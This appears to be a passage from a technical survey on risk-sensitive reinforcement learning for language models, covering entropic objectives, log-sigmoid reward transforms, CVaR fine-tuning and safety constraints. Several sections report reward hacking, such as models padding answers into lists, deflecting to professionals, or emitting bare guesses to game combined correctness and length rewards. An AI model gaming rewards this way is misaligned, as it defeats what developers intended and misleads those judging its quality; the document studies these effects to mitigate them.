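Policy-gradient methods, the family that language-model training uses, can optimize the entropic objective without learning V at all. Let Z = E[exp(ηR)], so that the objective is J = (1/η) log Z. By the chain rule, ∇J = ∇Z/(ηZ). The policy-gradient formula, with exp(ηR) in place of the reward, gives ∇Z = E[exp(ηR) ∇log π]. Subtracting the constant 1/η from every weight leaves the expected gradient unchanged, and the result is

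∇J = E[ w(R) ∇log π ], where w(R) = (exp(ηR)/E[exp(ηR)] − 1)/η.

In an episode with several actions, log π is the sum of their log-probabilities. As η goes to 0, the weight approaches R − E[R], the usual reward minus its mean. The table shows the weights when returns of 0, 1 and 2 are equally likely.

| η | Weight at return 0 | Weight at return 1 | Weight at return 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.00 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
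| near 0 | −1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −0.73 | −0.27 | 1.00 |

The difference is clearest for the middling return, which risk-averse training makes more likely and risk-seeking training makes less likely. The formula also limits the weights on one side. With negative η, no return can have a weight above 1/|η|, but a rare disaster can have a very large negative weight. With positive η, the limit applies to bad returns instead, and a rare success can dominate the update.

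Noorani and colleagues drop the logarithm and maximize (1/η) E[exp(ηR)] directly, which weights each sample by exp(ηR)/η. With a single starting state, the best policy is the same because the logarithm is increasing. But with many prompts and right-or-wrong rewards, taking the logarithm separately for each prompt shifts training towards hard prompts when η is positive, because of the logarithm's curvature. Jiang and colleagues keep the logarithm in their method for language models. The gradient then divides by the average of exp(ηR), which has to be estimated from a limited group of samples, so the estimated gradient is slightly biased.

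### Risk aversion as planning against an adversary

Let p be the distribution of outcomes that the agent expects. For negative η, the dual form described earlier is

(1/η) log E under p of exp(ηR) = min over q of { E under q of R + (1/|η|) KL(q ‖ p) }.

The adversary's best choice of q is q*, proportional to p exp(ηR), which shifts probability towards low returns. This is because the expression in braces equals the entropic objective plus KL(q ‖ q*)/|η|, which is smallest when q = q*. The algebra is the same as in the derivation of the optimal KL-penalized policy in the previous section.

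On the gamble between 0 and 2 with η = −1, the adversary raises the probability of 0 from 50% to 88%. This lowers the mean return to 0.24, and adding the KL penalty of 0.33 gives the certainty equivalent of 0.57. In a Markov decision process, the adversary can act at every step, because the logarithmic term in the equation for V is the same minimum, applied to the distribution over next states.

The dual form also implies that the mean return under any distribution q is at least the entropic objective minus KL(q ‖ p)/|η|. A policy with a high risk-averse objective must therefore still have a reasonably high mean return if the real environment differs a little from the training environment.

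Noorani and colleagues tested robustness on a simulated cart that has to balance a pole. They trained policies with a pole of length 0.5 and tested them with lengths from 0.2 to 0.8. At the original length, the methods with η = −0.1, 0 and 0.1 had similar average returns and tails. Both risk-sensitive methods learned faster than the one with η = 0 and performed better when the length changed. The guarantee implies an advantage only for negative η, so it cannot explain the whole result. Faster learning probably contributed, and Noorani and colleagues expect risk-seeking training to speed up learning under some settings.

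### From random environments to random text

Classical work treats risk as coming mainly from outside the agent. In *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023) reviewed 72 papers on safe reinforcement learning and defined risk factors as bad outcomes that an action can produce by chance, or dangers in situations the agent has not explored. They left out losses from the agent picking a worse action than it could have. In a typical example, Delétang and colleagues' test environment, an agent walks past water to reach a reward while a wind pushes it in a random direction half the time.

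In single-turn text training, the randomness comes from the policy's own sampling. The environment is deterministic, since adding a token has only one possible result and a fixed checker or reward model always gives the same response the same score. When the whole response counts as one action, the problem has a single step, and Sun and colleagues classify it as a contextual bandit. Time consistency is then irrelevant, which removes one of the main classical arguments for exponential utility over CVaR.

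The agent in the wind can take a route farther from the water, but it cannot remove the randomness that the wind causes. An unrestricted language model without a KL penalty can remove all of its own randomness, which is why transforms left its optimum unchanged in the previous section. The equation for V gives the same result, because when each action leads to a single next state, the logarithm and the exponential cancel and leave the ordinary Bellman equation.

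The adversary is also weaker here, because with fixed prompts and rewards it can only change how often the model gives each response. The guarantee therefore covers changes such as a different sampling temperature, which makes outputs more or less varied. It does not cover a reward model that scores responses wrongly, which a later section treats as a separate kind of uncertainty.

Environment randomness returns when a model works as an agent over many turns. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Goh, 2026) describes agents that see only part of their environment and must adapt as it changes. In *AEM* (2026), the states include tool outputs and web pages. A search may return nothing useful or a command may fail, and the model cannot prevent this by sampling its own text less randomly. The entropic gradient still applies unchanged, because the environment's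 probabilities do not depend on the model's parameters, so they drop out of ∇log π. But the adversary can now alter the environment's responses as well as the model's.

Whether risk aversion changes what such an agent does depends on the reward. *EPO* (2025) trains agents on simulated household and science tasks with no discounting and a final reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The lack of discounting suits exponential utility, but with only two possible rewards, no value of η changes the best policy for a single task. A harmless failure also receives the same reward as one in which the agent deletes important files.

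With graded rewards, a risk-averse objective can favor a safer action over one with a higher mean. Suppose that editing a live database directly earns 10 with probability 0.95 and −40 with probability 0.05, while working on a copy always earns 7. The direct edit has the higher mean, 7.5, but at η = −0.1 its certainty equivalent is about −11. Training on expected return, the objective in *AEM*, would favor the direct edit. Positive η would favor it even more strongly, because it gives extra weight to high-reward runs. That can make sense in a simulator, where a developer can discard the failed runs and keep the best one, but on a live database the damage from a failed run remains.

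## The log-sigmoid transform and priority on weak responses

Many concave functions would make training risk-averse, so a developer needs a reason to choose a particular one. Wang and colleagues derived the log-sigmoid from the goal that the trained model should respond as the reference policy does when its response happens to be good. That goal doesn't involve risk, but the log-sigmoid is concave, and it shifts the emphasis of training towards weak responses.

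### Deriving the transform from a standard of "good"

Let G be the event that a judge considers response y to prompt x good. By Bayes' rule, the good responses of the reference policy have the distribution

π0(y | x, G) ∝ π0(y | x) P(G | x, y).

KL-penalized training also reweights the reference policy, by the factor exp(u/τ). If u = log P(G | x, y), the two distributions are the same at τ = 1, and at other values of τ each response gets the weight P(G | x, y)^(1/τ). When 1/τ is a whole number n, this weight is the probability that n independent judges would all consider the response good, so lowering τ raises the standard.

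It remains to get P(G | x, y) from a reward model. If people had labelled single responses as good or bad, a model fitted to the labels would estimate this probability directly. Pairwise comparisons only determine the differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding any amount C(x) to all the scores for a prompt changes no predicted choice, but it moves those scores to a different part of a curved transform. Wang and colleagues therefore call a response good if a judge would prefer it to a chosen reference response to the same prompt. If the reference response has score r_ref, the Bradley-Terry model gives this event probability σ(r − r_ref), and the transform is

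u(r) = log σ(r − r_ref).

### How risk aversion grows with the reward

The slope of the log-sigmoid is 1 − σ(r − r_ref), and its second derivative is −σ(r − r_ref) times that slope. The Arrow-Pratt coefficient is therefore σ(r − r_ref), which is also the probability that the response beats the reference response.

| Probability of beating the reference (= coefficient) | r − r_ref | u | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
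| 0.01 | −4.60 | −4.61 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | −2.20 | −2.30 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.69 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | −0.11 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | −0.010 | 0.01 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | −0.001 | 0.001 |

The transform is nearly risk-neutral far below the reference, where it behaves like the raw reward. Far above the reference, u is approximately −exp(−(r − r_ref)), which is exponential utility with η = −1. The slope never exceeds the raw reward's slope of 1, so weak responses gain priority only because improvements to strong ones count for less. A very poor response therefore gets hardly any more emphasis than a moderately poor one.

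Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with two responses that beat the reference with probabilities 0.99 and 0.999. At τ = 1, training on raw rewards multiplies the odds of the better response relative to the other by 10, while the log-sigmoid multiplies them by only 0.999/0.99, or 1.01. They argue that if the reference response is already good, a person would see little difference between the two, and a learned reward model probably can't tell them apart reliably. The two methods nearly agree on weak responses. For responses that beat the reference with probabilities 0.01 and 0.1, raw rewards multiply the odds by 11 and the log-sigmoid multiplies them by 10.

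In practice, τ is much lower than 1. The smallest values Wang and colleagues used for helpfulness were about 0.09 with raw rewards and 0.02 with transformed rewards. At these values, the formula for the ideal policy gives factors of about 250 billion and 1.6, respectively, for the first pair. As in the earlier three-response example, the transformed reward needed a lower τ to reach the same KL divergence.

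### Adding log-probabilities as a logical AND

Developers often want responses to be good in several ways at once, such as helpful and harmless, and train a separate reward model for each. The usual method is to add the scores, perhaps with weights, which allows a high score on one property to compensate for a low score on another. Wang and colleagues instead condition on a response being good on every property. If the judgments are independent, the probability of this is the product of the separate probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum:

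u = Σ log σ(r_i − r_ref,i), summed over properties i.

Suppose one response beats the reference with probability 0.9 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another does so with probability 0.45 on one and 0.99 on the other. Their raw scores, measured from the references, both sum to 4.39, so training on the raw sum doesn't change their relative odds. The first response has a 0.81 probability of being good on both properties, and the second has a 0.45 probability. Training on the transformed sum at τ = 1 therefore multiplies the odds of the first response relative to the second by about 1.8.

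The independence assumption applies to judgments of a fixed response to a fixed prompt, so helpfulness and harmlessness can still be correlated across responses. The assumption could fail if, for example, a careless reading led a judge to misjudge both properties. This would make little difference for the two responses in the example, because under any dependence the first has a probability between 0.8 and 0.9 of being good on both properties, and the second has a probability between 0.44 and 0.45. The assumption matters more for middling responses. If a response has probability 0.5 of being good on each property, its probability of being good on both could be anything from 0 to 0.5.

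The reference values also take the place of the weights in an ordinary weighted sum. Lowering the reference value for harmlessness makes the transformed harmlessness reward flatten at a lower score, so training then concentrates on helpfulness.

### Experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness

Wang and colleagues trained PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google language model, on public datasets of dialogues in which people had chosen the more helpful or the more harmless of two responses. Their reward models were versions of the 220-million-parameter T5-base. For helpfulness, they set r_ref to an estimate of the 85th percentile of the scores, using an estimator built from 64 responses per prompt sampled from the reference policy. For harmlessness, the reference was a stock refusal like "I can't answer that".

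They judged the results with a larger T5 reward model not used in training and with a prompted PaLM 2 model. On both tasks and with both judges, the transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw reward at every KL divergence, so the gain did not come merely from a change in training strength. The larger T5 model may share some of the training reward's errors because both were trained on the same preference data, but the similar results from PaLM 2 make this less of a concern.

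At roughly equal KL divergence, the transformed reward also produced fewer very low and very high scores. Wang and colleagues interpret the drop in very high scores as a reduction in reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in the reward model. To check, they counted two shortcuts. Models trained on the raw helpfulness reward often formatted their answers as lists, and models trained on the raw harmlessness reward often told users to consult a doctor, therapist or other professional. Both shortcuts were much less common after training on transformed rewards.

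For the combined task, a response won if it beat the reference policy's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The sum of transformed rewards did better than the best weighted sum of raw rewards, both in training and in best-of-N sampling with up to 191 responses. Best-of-N sampling involves no training, and with a single reward, an increasing transform never changes which response scores highest, so any gain there must come from the way the transform combines the two rewards. At high KL divergence, performance with the raw sum deteriorated badly. Training pushed the policy toward very high harmlessness scores, and the policy then exploited the helpfulness model more heavily to keep the helpfulness score up as well.

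An ablation on helpfulness tested the two parts of the transform separately. Subtracting r_ref from the raw reward made no difference, as expected from the formula for the optimal policy. Applying the log-sigmoid with a reference of zero for every prompt performed worse than the raw reward. A score of zero may be excellent for one prompt and poor for another. If the reference is too high for a prompt, the transform is almost linear and has no effect, and if it is too low, training stops improving responses that are still weak.

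### Priority for the worse-off in welfare theory

In ethics, prioritarianism is the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. *Eigenism* (2026), which cites Derek Parfit for the view, expresses it by applying a concave function to each person's wellbeing. Welfare economists often use the isoelastic family of functions, associated with Anthony Atkinson, in which one parameter sets how much priority the worse off get. At one extreme the function is linear, which gives utilitarianism, and at the other only the worst-off person matters. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018) cites a theorem that, under a few axioms including symmetry between people, every continuous welfare function is a sum of w(b) over people, where b is a person's benefit. Averaging u(r) over responses has the same mathematical form.

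The logarithm lies between the two extremes of the isoelastic family. If we treat a response's probability of beating the reference as its wellbeing, the log-sigmoid gives worse-off responses this intermediate degree of priority. Raising one response's probability of winning from 5% to 10% counts as much as raising another's from 50% to 100%.

However, the transform prioritizes weak responses, not badly served people. Because r_ref depends on the prompt, a response counts as weak only relative to what the reference policy usually produces for that prompt. A user whose question the model always answers badly gets no extra priority, since the reference for that question is equally bad. A common reference for all users would be closer to prioritarianism, but comparison data don't put scores for different prompts on a common scale.

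Wang and colleagues aim to satisfy every property, a goal they distinguish from combining the preferences of people who disagree. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) applies welfare functions to the problem of combining preferences. It uses a reward model to predict how much each member of a group will agree with a candidate statement, then selects a statement using a welfare function that can range from utilitarian to egalitarian. In an experiment with human participants, the choice between three such functions made no detectable difference. The paper attributes this partly to the fact that even the utilitarian function raised agreement among the least satisfied members, so all three functions tended to favor similar statements.

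### Other saturating rewards

In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) borrow the isoelastic function, which economists use to model risk aversion, and apply it to rewards above a threshold. Below the threshold, their transform is a straight line whose slope they can increase. With the best settings they found, the transform is 2r for negative rewards and log(1 + r) for positive ones. They trained Gemma 2B, another small Google model, on the sum of a helpfulness reward and a harmlessness reward, and transformed only the harmlessness reward.

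A larger Gemma model compared the results with those from training on the plain sum. Excluding ties, it rated the transformed version more harmless 75% of the time and more helpful 52% of the time. With ties counted as half a win, the harmlessness figure was 61%. Replacing the logarithm with a straight line of slope 1 lowered the 61% to 57% but raised helpfulness from 52% to 59%, so most of the benefit came from the steeper slope below the threshold. The baseline weighted the two rewards equally, and a plain sum with more weight on harmlessness might have produced some of the same gain.

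Keeping the logarithm but reducing the lower slope to 1 gives a curve closer to the log-sigmoid. It performed badly, and helpfulness fell to 27% because the model often avoided the question. This is surprising because flattening the harmlessness reward should weaken the incentive to be evasive. The result may reflect the sensitivity to settings that Maura-Rivero and colleagues acknowledge. They also set the threshold to zero for every prompt, which hurt performance in Wang and colleagues' ablation.

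*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) drops the logarithm and uses σ(r − r_ref), averaged over several reference responses. If the Bradley-Terry model is right, the expected reward is the win rate against the reference responses. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) similarly assumes, in analyzing training from human feedback, that the reward equals the probability q that a response is acceptable. KL-penalized training then weights each response by exp(q/τ), whereas the log-sigmoid gives the weight q^(1/τ). At τ = 1, raising q from 0.01 to 0.1 multiplies a response's weight by 1.09 under the sigmoid and by 10 under the log-sigmoid.

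The sigmoid flattens at both ends, so it does not prioritize the weakest responses. Its Arrow-Pratt coefficient is 2σ(r − r_ref) − 1, which makes it risk-seeking below the reference and risk-averse above it. The table compares the slopes of the three transforms, with the piecewise transform's threshold at r_ref.

| Transform of z = r − r_ref | Slope at z = −4.6 | Slope at z = 0 | Slope at z = 4.6 |
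|---|---|---|---|
| log σ(z) | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| σ(z) | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 2z below 0, log(1 + z) above | 2 | 2 below, 1 above | 0.18 |

Fu and colleagues tested the log-sigmoid as a baseline, training Gemma2-2B with PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that uses a second network, called a critic, to predict rewards. After one pass through the data, they compared each trained model with its starting point on the general instructions in AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusting win rates for response length. The model trained on raw rewards had a win rate of 0.1%, compared with 48% for the log-sigmoid model and 71% for the sigmoid model. The log-sigmoid prevented most of the damage, but by this measure the model was no better than before training. During training, the log-sigmoid model's win rate on held-out prompts also fell while its reward kept rising.

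This does not show that the sigmoid has the better curvature, because part of its advantage over the log-sigmoid may come from limiting rewards to a small range, from 0 to 1, which acts like a stronger KL penalty. Rescaling rewards by their running minimum and maximum gives the same range and reached 67%, even though it is linear at any given moment. Fu and colleagues used a very weak penalty of 0.005, and in their separate test with unshaped rewards, raising τ from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate. Comparing the sigmoid and log-sigmoid at equal KL divergence would remove the difference in strength.

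Fu and colleagues' own explanation is that large rewards are hard for the critic to predict, which makes its errors large and the updates unstable. The log-sigmoid has no lower bound, so it can still produce large negative rewards. This explanation fits the sigmoid's smaller effect under GRPO, which has no critic. But GRPO also cancels differences in scale, so the result fits either account. Fu and colleagues report that the sigmoid did little to improve the best checkpoint. Its main benefit was to keep the win rate high for longer, so the exact stopping point mattered less. A later section covers why bounded rewards limit the harm from extreme scoring errors.

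Gans asks whether a developer should build a preference into training at all. He argues that if the trade-offs may change, the developer should train a scorer to estimate calibrated probabilities and apply the preference afterwards, for example by setting a threshold for acceptable responses. Building the preference into the model avoids having to generate and compare several responses, but it limits the model to one set of trade-offs.

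### Conjunction with graded and right-or-wrong rewards

Recent systems often combine rewards with a geometric mean, which is the exponential of an average of logarithms and so ranks responses as a sum of logs does. *C-MORAL* (2026), a method for designing molecules with language models, uses it as a differentiable AND, because a plain average allowed the model to maximize an easy property while violating another. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) applies a weighted geometric mean to lists of recommended items. It rescales each objective to run from 0 to 1 within a group of sampled lists, then raises any value below 0.0001 to 0.0001. With two equally weighted objectives, a list that is best on one and worst on the other scores 0.01, compared with about 0.5 under a plain average. The rescaling makes this penalty harsh, because it applies even when the list is worst by a tiny margin. The paper notes that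 geometric aggregation does not guarantee improvement on every objective.

With right-or-wrong rewards, the log-sigmoid loses its AND effect in GRPO training. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that applying the same transform to each check gives the same training weights as a plain sum. As with a single right-or-wrong reward, the transform only shifts and rescales the total, and GRPO cancels both changes. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the two methods gave the same results apart from random variation between runs.

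In one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B received one reward for answering a mathematics problem correctly and another for using fewer than 200 tokens. When trained on the plain sum of the two rewards, it learned to output a bare guess of about nine tokens. Its pass@4 was 14%, no better than before training, compared with 48% after training on correctness alone. Training with a strict AND, which gives a reward only if the answer is both correct and short, also resulted in 14%. This is probably because a guess sometimes passes both checks, and guessing is easier to learn than reasoning correctly in fewer than 200 tokens.

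Li and colleagues' solution was to reward shortness only when the answer is correct. A correct answer earns half the reward, a correct and short answer earns all of it, and a wrong answer earns nothing. This gave a pass@4 of 45%, with responses a third shorter than when training on correctness alone. To decide which reward gets priority, they train briefly on each one separately and choose the one that changes the policy least. In all their experiments, this was correctness.

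In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) instead change the weights of the rewards during training. A reward gains weight if its average lags behind the others, if it remains volatile, or if it has stopped improving. Because the priority depends on averages over many responses, it still works when individual rewards are only 0 or 1. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with rewards for accuracy, format and length, and tested it on three mathematics benchmarks. Fixed equal weights lowered its average accuracy from 56% to 38%, while adaptive weights raised it to 61%. Adaptive weights did worse on the easier rewards, with an average format score of 70, compared with 94 for fixed weights. For DeepSeek-Math-7B, a weaker model, accuracy was 19% with adaptive weights and 16% with fixed ones, with almost no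 loss in format or length.

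## Training against the worst outputs with conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages the worst fraction α of rewards and ignores the rest, whereas the log-sigmoid shifts priority towards weak responses gradually. Researchers have used CVaR mainly in safety training, where a model that is usually polite but occasionally abusive may be unacceptable.

### A reward with a moving ceiling

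CVaR has an equivalent form that suits gradient-based training:

CVaR = max over c of { c − E[(c − r)₊]/α },

where (z)₊ is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Raising c slightly increases the first term by the same amount, and increases the subtracted term by that amount times P(r < c)/α. The two effects balance when a fraction α of rewards lies below c. The best c is therefore the α-quantile of the rewards, and the expression then equals the average reward below it.

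For a fixed c, (c − r)₊ is c − min(r, c), so the expression becomes

E[min(r, c)]/α − c(1/α − 1).

Only the first term depends on the policy, so with a fixed threshold c, CVaR training is ordinary training on the concave transform min(r, c)/α, which has slope 1/α below c and is flat above it. But as the policy improves, its α-quantile rises and the threshold rises with it, so responses that used to be above the threshold can fall below it.

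A moving threshold can trap training at a poor solution. In the earlier example with rewards 0, 2 and 4 and reference probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, CVaR minus the KL penalty has two local maxima when τ = 1 and α = ½.

| Policy | P(reward 0) | P(reward 2) | P(reward 4) | Mean reward | CVaR minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.056 | 0.332 | 0.612 | 3.11 | 1.30 |
| CVaR, threshold at 2 | 0.018 | 0.786 | 0.196 | 2.36 | 1.33 |
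| CVaR, threshold at 4 | 0.002 | 0.068 | 0.930 | 3.86 | 1.77 |

When the threshold is 2, a reward of 4 counts for no more than a reward of 2. Training that starts from the reference policy will probably stop with the threshold at 2, giving few bad responses but a lower mean reward than ordinary training. If ordinary training comes first, more than half of the responses earn 4, so the threshold starts at 4 and CVaR training can reach the better maximum. The policy at that maximum is the same one that ordinary training produces with τ halved, because no reward exceeds the threshold and the factor 1/α doubles the rewards. Stronger training can therefore account for part of the apparent risk aversion.

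### Risk-averse fine-tuning against toxic text

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) introduces risk aversion gradually for a similar reason. The model starts from supervised training on positive or non-toxic text, so that it sometimes produces a good completion even for a hostile prompt. In each iteration, it completes 128 prompts once each, and a classifier scores the completions. For the first 30 iterations, the algorithm updates the model on all 128, using PPO with a KL penalty. After that, it uses only the lowest-scoring completions, and the number it keeps falls steadily, reaching a fraction α of the batch when training is 95% complete.

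In the main experiment on movie reviews, α was 0.4 and training lasted 194 iterations. The algorithm therefore reached its final level of 52 completions only at iteration 185. It discarded about a quarter of the completions it generated over the whole run. In the experiment on toxic comments, where α was 0.2, it discarded more than a third.

The update is in effect ordinary training on the hardest part of each batch, rather than an exact CVaR gradient. The exact gradient weights each kept completion by its score minus the threshold, which is never positive, so it can only make those completions less likely. PPO instead compares completions with a critic's predictions and normalizes the differences, so the better ones among those kept become more likely.

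Chaudhary and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). One task was to continue a movie review so that it sounded positive. The others were to continue Wikipedia discussion comments and general web text without toxic language. Higher scores in the table are better, and the scales differ between tasks.

| Task and model | Prompts | Ordinary training | Risk-averse training |
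|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, GPT-2 | worst | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Wikipedia comments, GPT-2 | worst | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| Web text, GPT-2 | worst | 2.56 | 2.83 |
| Web text, GPT-2 | all | 4.29 | 4.58 |
| Movie reviews, GPT-J | worst | −1.51 | −1.11 |
| Movie reviews, GPT-J | all | 1.01 | 1.24 |

The first three rows average three training runs, and the others come from one run each. The movie-review result for GPT-2 is noisy, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51. "Worst" means the prompts whose own text scores lowest. The figures are average scores on hostile or negative prompts and don't show how often an ordinary prompt gets a toxic completion. The classifiers that scored these results also supplied the training rewards.

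The tail in training also differs, because the algorithm pools one completion from each of 128 prompts. A low score can therefore come from a hard prompt or an unlucky sample, and the algorithm treats both alike.

Risk-averse training also achieved a higher average score over all prompts, which is surprising because ordinary training is designed to maximize that average. When Chaudhary and colleagues lowered α from 0.4 to 0.2 on movie reviews, the average score rose further, from 1.57 to 1.76. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a fixed set of positive texts, also rose, from 46.3 to 48.6. One explanation is that the model has little left to learn from easy prompts, so it improves faster by training on hard ones. Another is that the risk-averse model moved farther from the reference policy. Both methods adjusted τ towards the same target divergence, but the settings limited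 the change in τ to a factor of 1.6 during the movie-review run, so the final divergences may have differed.

Either explanation is more likely than a true difference in risk attitude because of where the KL penalty is placed. Chaudhary and colleagues include the penalty in each completion's score, r − τ log(π/π0). Under the ideal policy for ordinary training, this score equals τ log Z for every response to a prompt, as derived earlier, so there is no bad tail to improve. This policy has the highest possible mean score, and CVaR can never exceed the mean, so it is also optimal for every α. No policy does better even when the tail pools several prompts. Any effect of α must therefore come from limited model capacity, unfinished training or the approximations in the algorithm.

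### Choosing the level of risk aversion at inference

A model trained in this way has a fixed α. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train one model that takes α as an input, so a user can ask for more caution in a medical setting than in creative writing. A small network converts α into a mixture of five small sets of corrections to the model's attention weights.

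Training uses the form of CVaR with an explicit threshold, c. A second network predicts c from the prompt and α. It raises its prediction when less than a fraction α of the sampled responses score below c, and lowers it when more do. The model generates 32 responses to each prompt, so each tail consists of bad samples for a single prompt, and the objective averages these tails over prompts. Training keeps every response, and those above the threshold all receive the same weight and still serve as examples of acceptable output.

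In the main experiments, Liu and colleagues trained their adjustable model, based on the 70-million-parameter Pythia-70M, at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. They then tested the values in between by generating 64 responses per prompt and averaging the lowest-scoring fraction. On a task of avoiding harmful answers, the worst 20% of responses averaged −2.83 before training and 8.54 afterwards. A separate model trained for α = 0.2 by Chaudhary and colleagues' method scored 8.58, and the best of five models trained at the other values scored 8.48. The differences between these three trained models' scores are smaller than the variation between runs. An independent AI judge preferred the separate model to the adjustable one 56% of the time at α = 0.2, and between 49% and 54% of the time in the other comparisons. An untrained model with the desired α described in its prompt scored 0.98.

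The adjustable model had 1% more parameters than a single fixed model and took 8% longer to train. For Pythia-2.8B, training took 25% longer. This still takes much less compute than training five models.

Results from the fixed models also show how tail training affects the rest of the distribution. The table gives Pythia-70M's average score over the worst 20% and the worst 80% of responses.

| Trained at | Harm, worst 20% | Harm, worst 80% | Movie reviews, worst 20% | Movie reviews, worst 80% | Toxicity, worst 20% | Toxicity, worst 80% |
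|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 | −0.105 | −0.086 |
| α = 0.5 | 5.75 | 9.10 | 0.45 | 0.84 | −0.174 | −0.083 |
| α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 | −0.292 | −0.094 |

On movie reviews, the model trained at α = 0.1 does best on the worst responses but worst on the broad average. On the two safety tasks, the α = 0.1 model beats the α = 0.9 model on both measures. A fully trained model should beat the others on roughly the measure it was trained for, so the α = 0.9 models probably hadn't reached their optimum. Safety tasks may also involve less of a trade-off between the two measures, because one bland reply is acceptable for many prompts.

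These numbers need replication. On each of the three tasks, every score reported for the fixed Pythia-2.8B models equals the Pythia-70M score plus a constant, which is exactly 0.05 on the harm task. The Llama-3.1-8B scores on that task all exceed Pythia-70M's by 0.11 or 0.12. Separate training runs of such different models are very unlikely to produce this pattern, so the results for the larger models cannot count as independent confirmation.

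Liu and colleagues prove that a model that is nearly optimal at the trained values of α is also nearly optimal between them, provided that its outputs change smoothly with α. The bound on the error grows as the smallest α shrinks, so the guarantee is weakest for the most cautious settings. The proof does not show how to choose α, and they note that no field has a generally accepted procedure for doing so. They recommend that developers of high-stakes applications limit users to a tested range, because a user could otherwise raise α and make the model less careful.

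### Do good outputs offset harmful ones?

Both papers criticize Safe RLHF, a 2023 method that trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score the cost of harm. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) explains that the policy maximizes expected helpfulness while keeping the expected cost below a limit. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes this as a relaxation of a stricter rule that every possible response should have a cost below 0, and says the stricter rule is hard to enforce with neural networks. The objection to Safe RLHF is that very safe responses can offset harmful ones in the average. If 90% of responses cost −3 and 10% cost 20, the average is −0.7, which satisfies a limit of 0. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee that the trained model meets its limit,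 but the limit still applies to expected harm.

Safe responses can offset harmful ones in the average, but this affects training only indirectly. Safe RLHF maximizes reward minus λ times cost, and adjusts λ until the average cost meets the limit. For a given λ and an unrestricted policy, the relative odds of two responses to a prompt depend only on their own rewards and costs, so making a third response safer doesn't weaken the pressure against a harmful one. Offsetting happens when safe responses bring the average under the limit, because λ then falls and the pressure against harmful responses weakens. It can also happen through shared parameters, when an update makes harmless answers even safer but harmful ones worse. Keeping λ fixed prevents the first kind of offsetting but not the second.

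CVaR reduces offsetting but doesn't eliminate it, because it is also an average. With α = 0.4, mediocre responses in the worst 40% can still offset a terrible one.

### Constraining the whole distribution of costs

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the whole distribution of costs with that of the reference policy. Let Q(q) be the cost that a fraction q of the policy's responses stay at or below, and let Q₀(q) be the same for the reference policy. If Q(q) is no higher than Q₀(q) for any q, the policy is at least as safe at every level of severity, a relation known as first-order stochastic dominance. Training has to achieve a minimum total improvement κ:

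∫ w(q) (Q₀(q) − Q(q))₊ dq ≥ κ.

The weights w(q) determine how much each part of the cost distribution counts, so the same algorithm can train for different attitudes to risk. Averaging costs with weights that never decrease as q rises gives a spectral risk measure. Equal weights give the mean, and equal weights on only the highest-cost 10% give CVaR with α = 0.1. Chittepu and colleagues used exponential weights, which rise smoothly and count the highest-cost response about 20 times as much as the lowest-cost one.

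Their guarantee that meeting the constraint lowers the chosen risk measure by at least κ holds only if the policy is no worse than the reference anywhere in the cost distribution, because the formula counts improvements and ignores deteriorations. Suppose that, with equal weights, costs fall by 30 throughout the safer half of the distribution and rise by 40 throughout the other half. The formula gives 15, which satisfies the constraint for κ = 10, although the average cost has risen by 5. A limit on average cost would have prevented this. Chittepu and colleagues say that the deteriorations typically shrink towards zero as training converges.

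The method samples two responses per prompt and pools their costs across prompts. It gives each response a safety bonus based on a smoothed comparison of the two cost distributions, with larger bonuses for lower costs. The algorithm estimates how an update moves a quantile without dividing by the density of costs at that point, because the density is unknown. As a result, the bonus depends largely on a response's rank among the sampled costs. An extreme failure therefore gets little more emphasis than the next worst response, which weakens the method where severity matters most.

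Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with κ = 10 and compared it with Safe RLHF under a cost limit of −10. The two settings required about the same improvement because the reference policy's average cost was near 0. The trained cost model judged which responses were safe. In an independent test, GPT-4o-mini compared responses to adversarial prompts from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, and some comparisons were ties.

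| Method | Safe responses | HarmBench wins against Safe RLHF | HarmBench losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 55% | – | – |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| Dominance, equal weights | 92% | 38% | 40% |
| Dominance, CVaR weights | 97% | 29% | 25% |
| Dominance, exponential weights | 96% | 28% | 20% |

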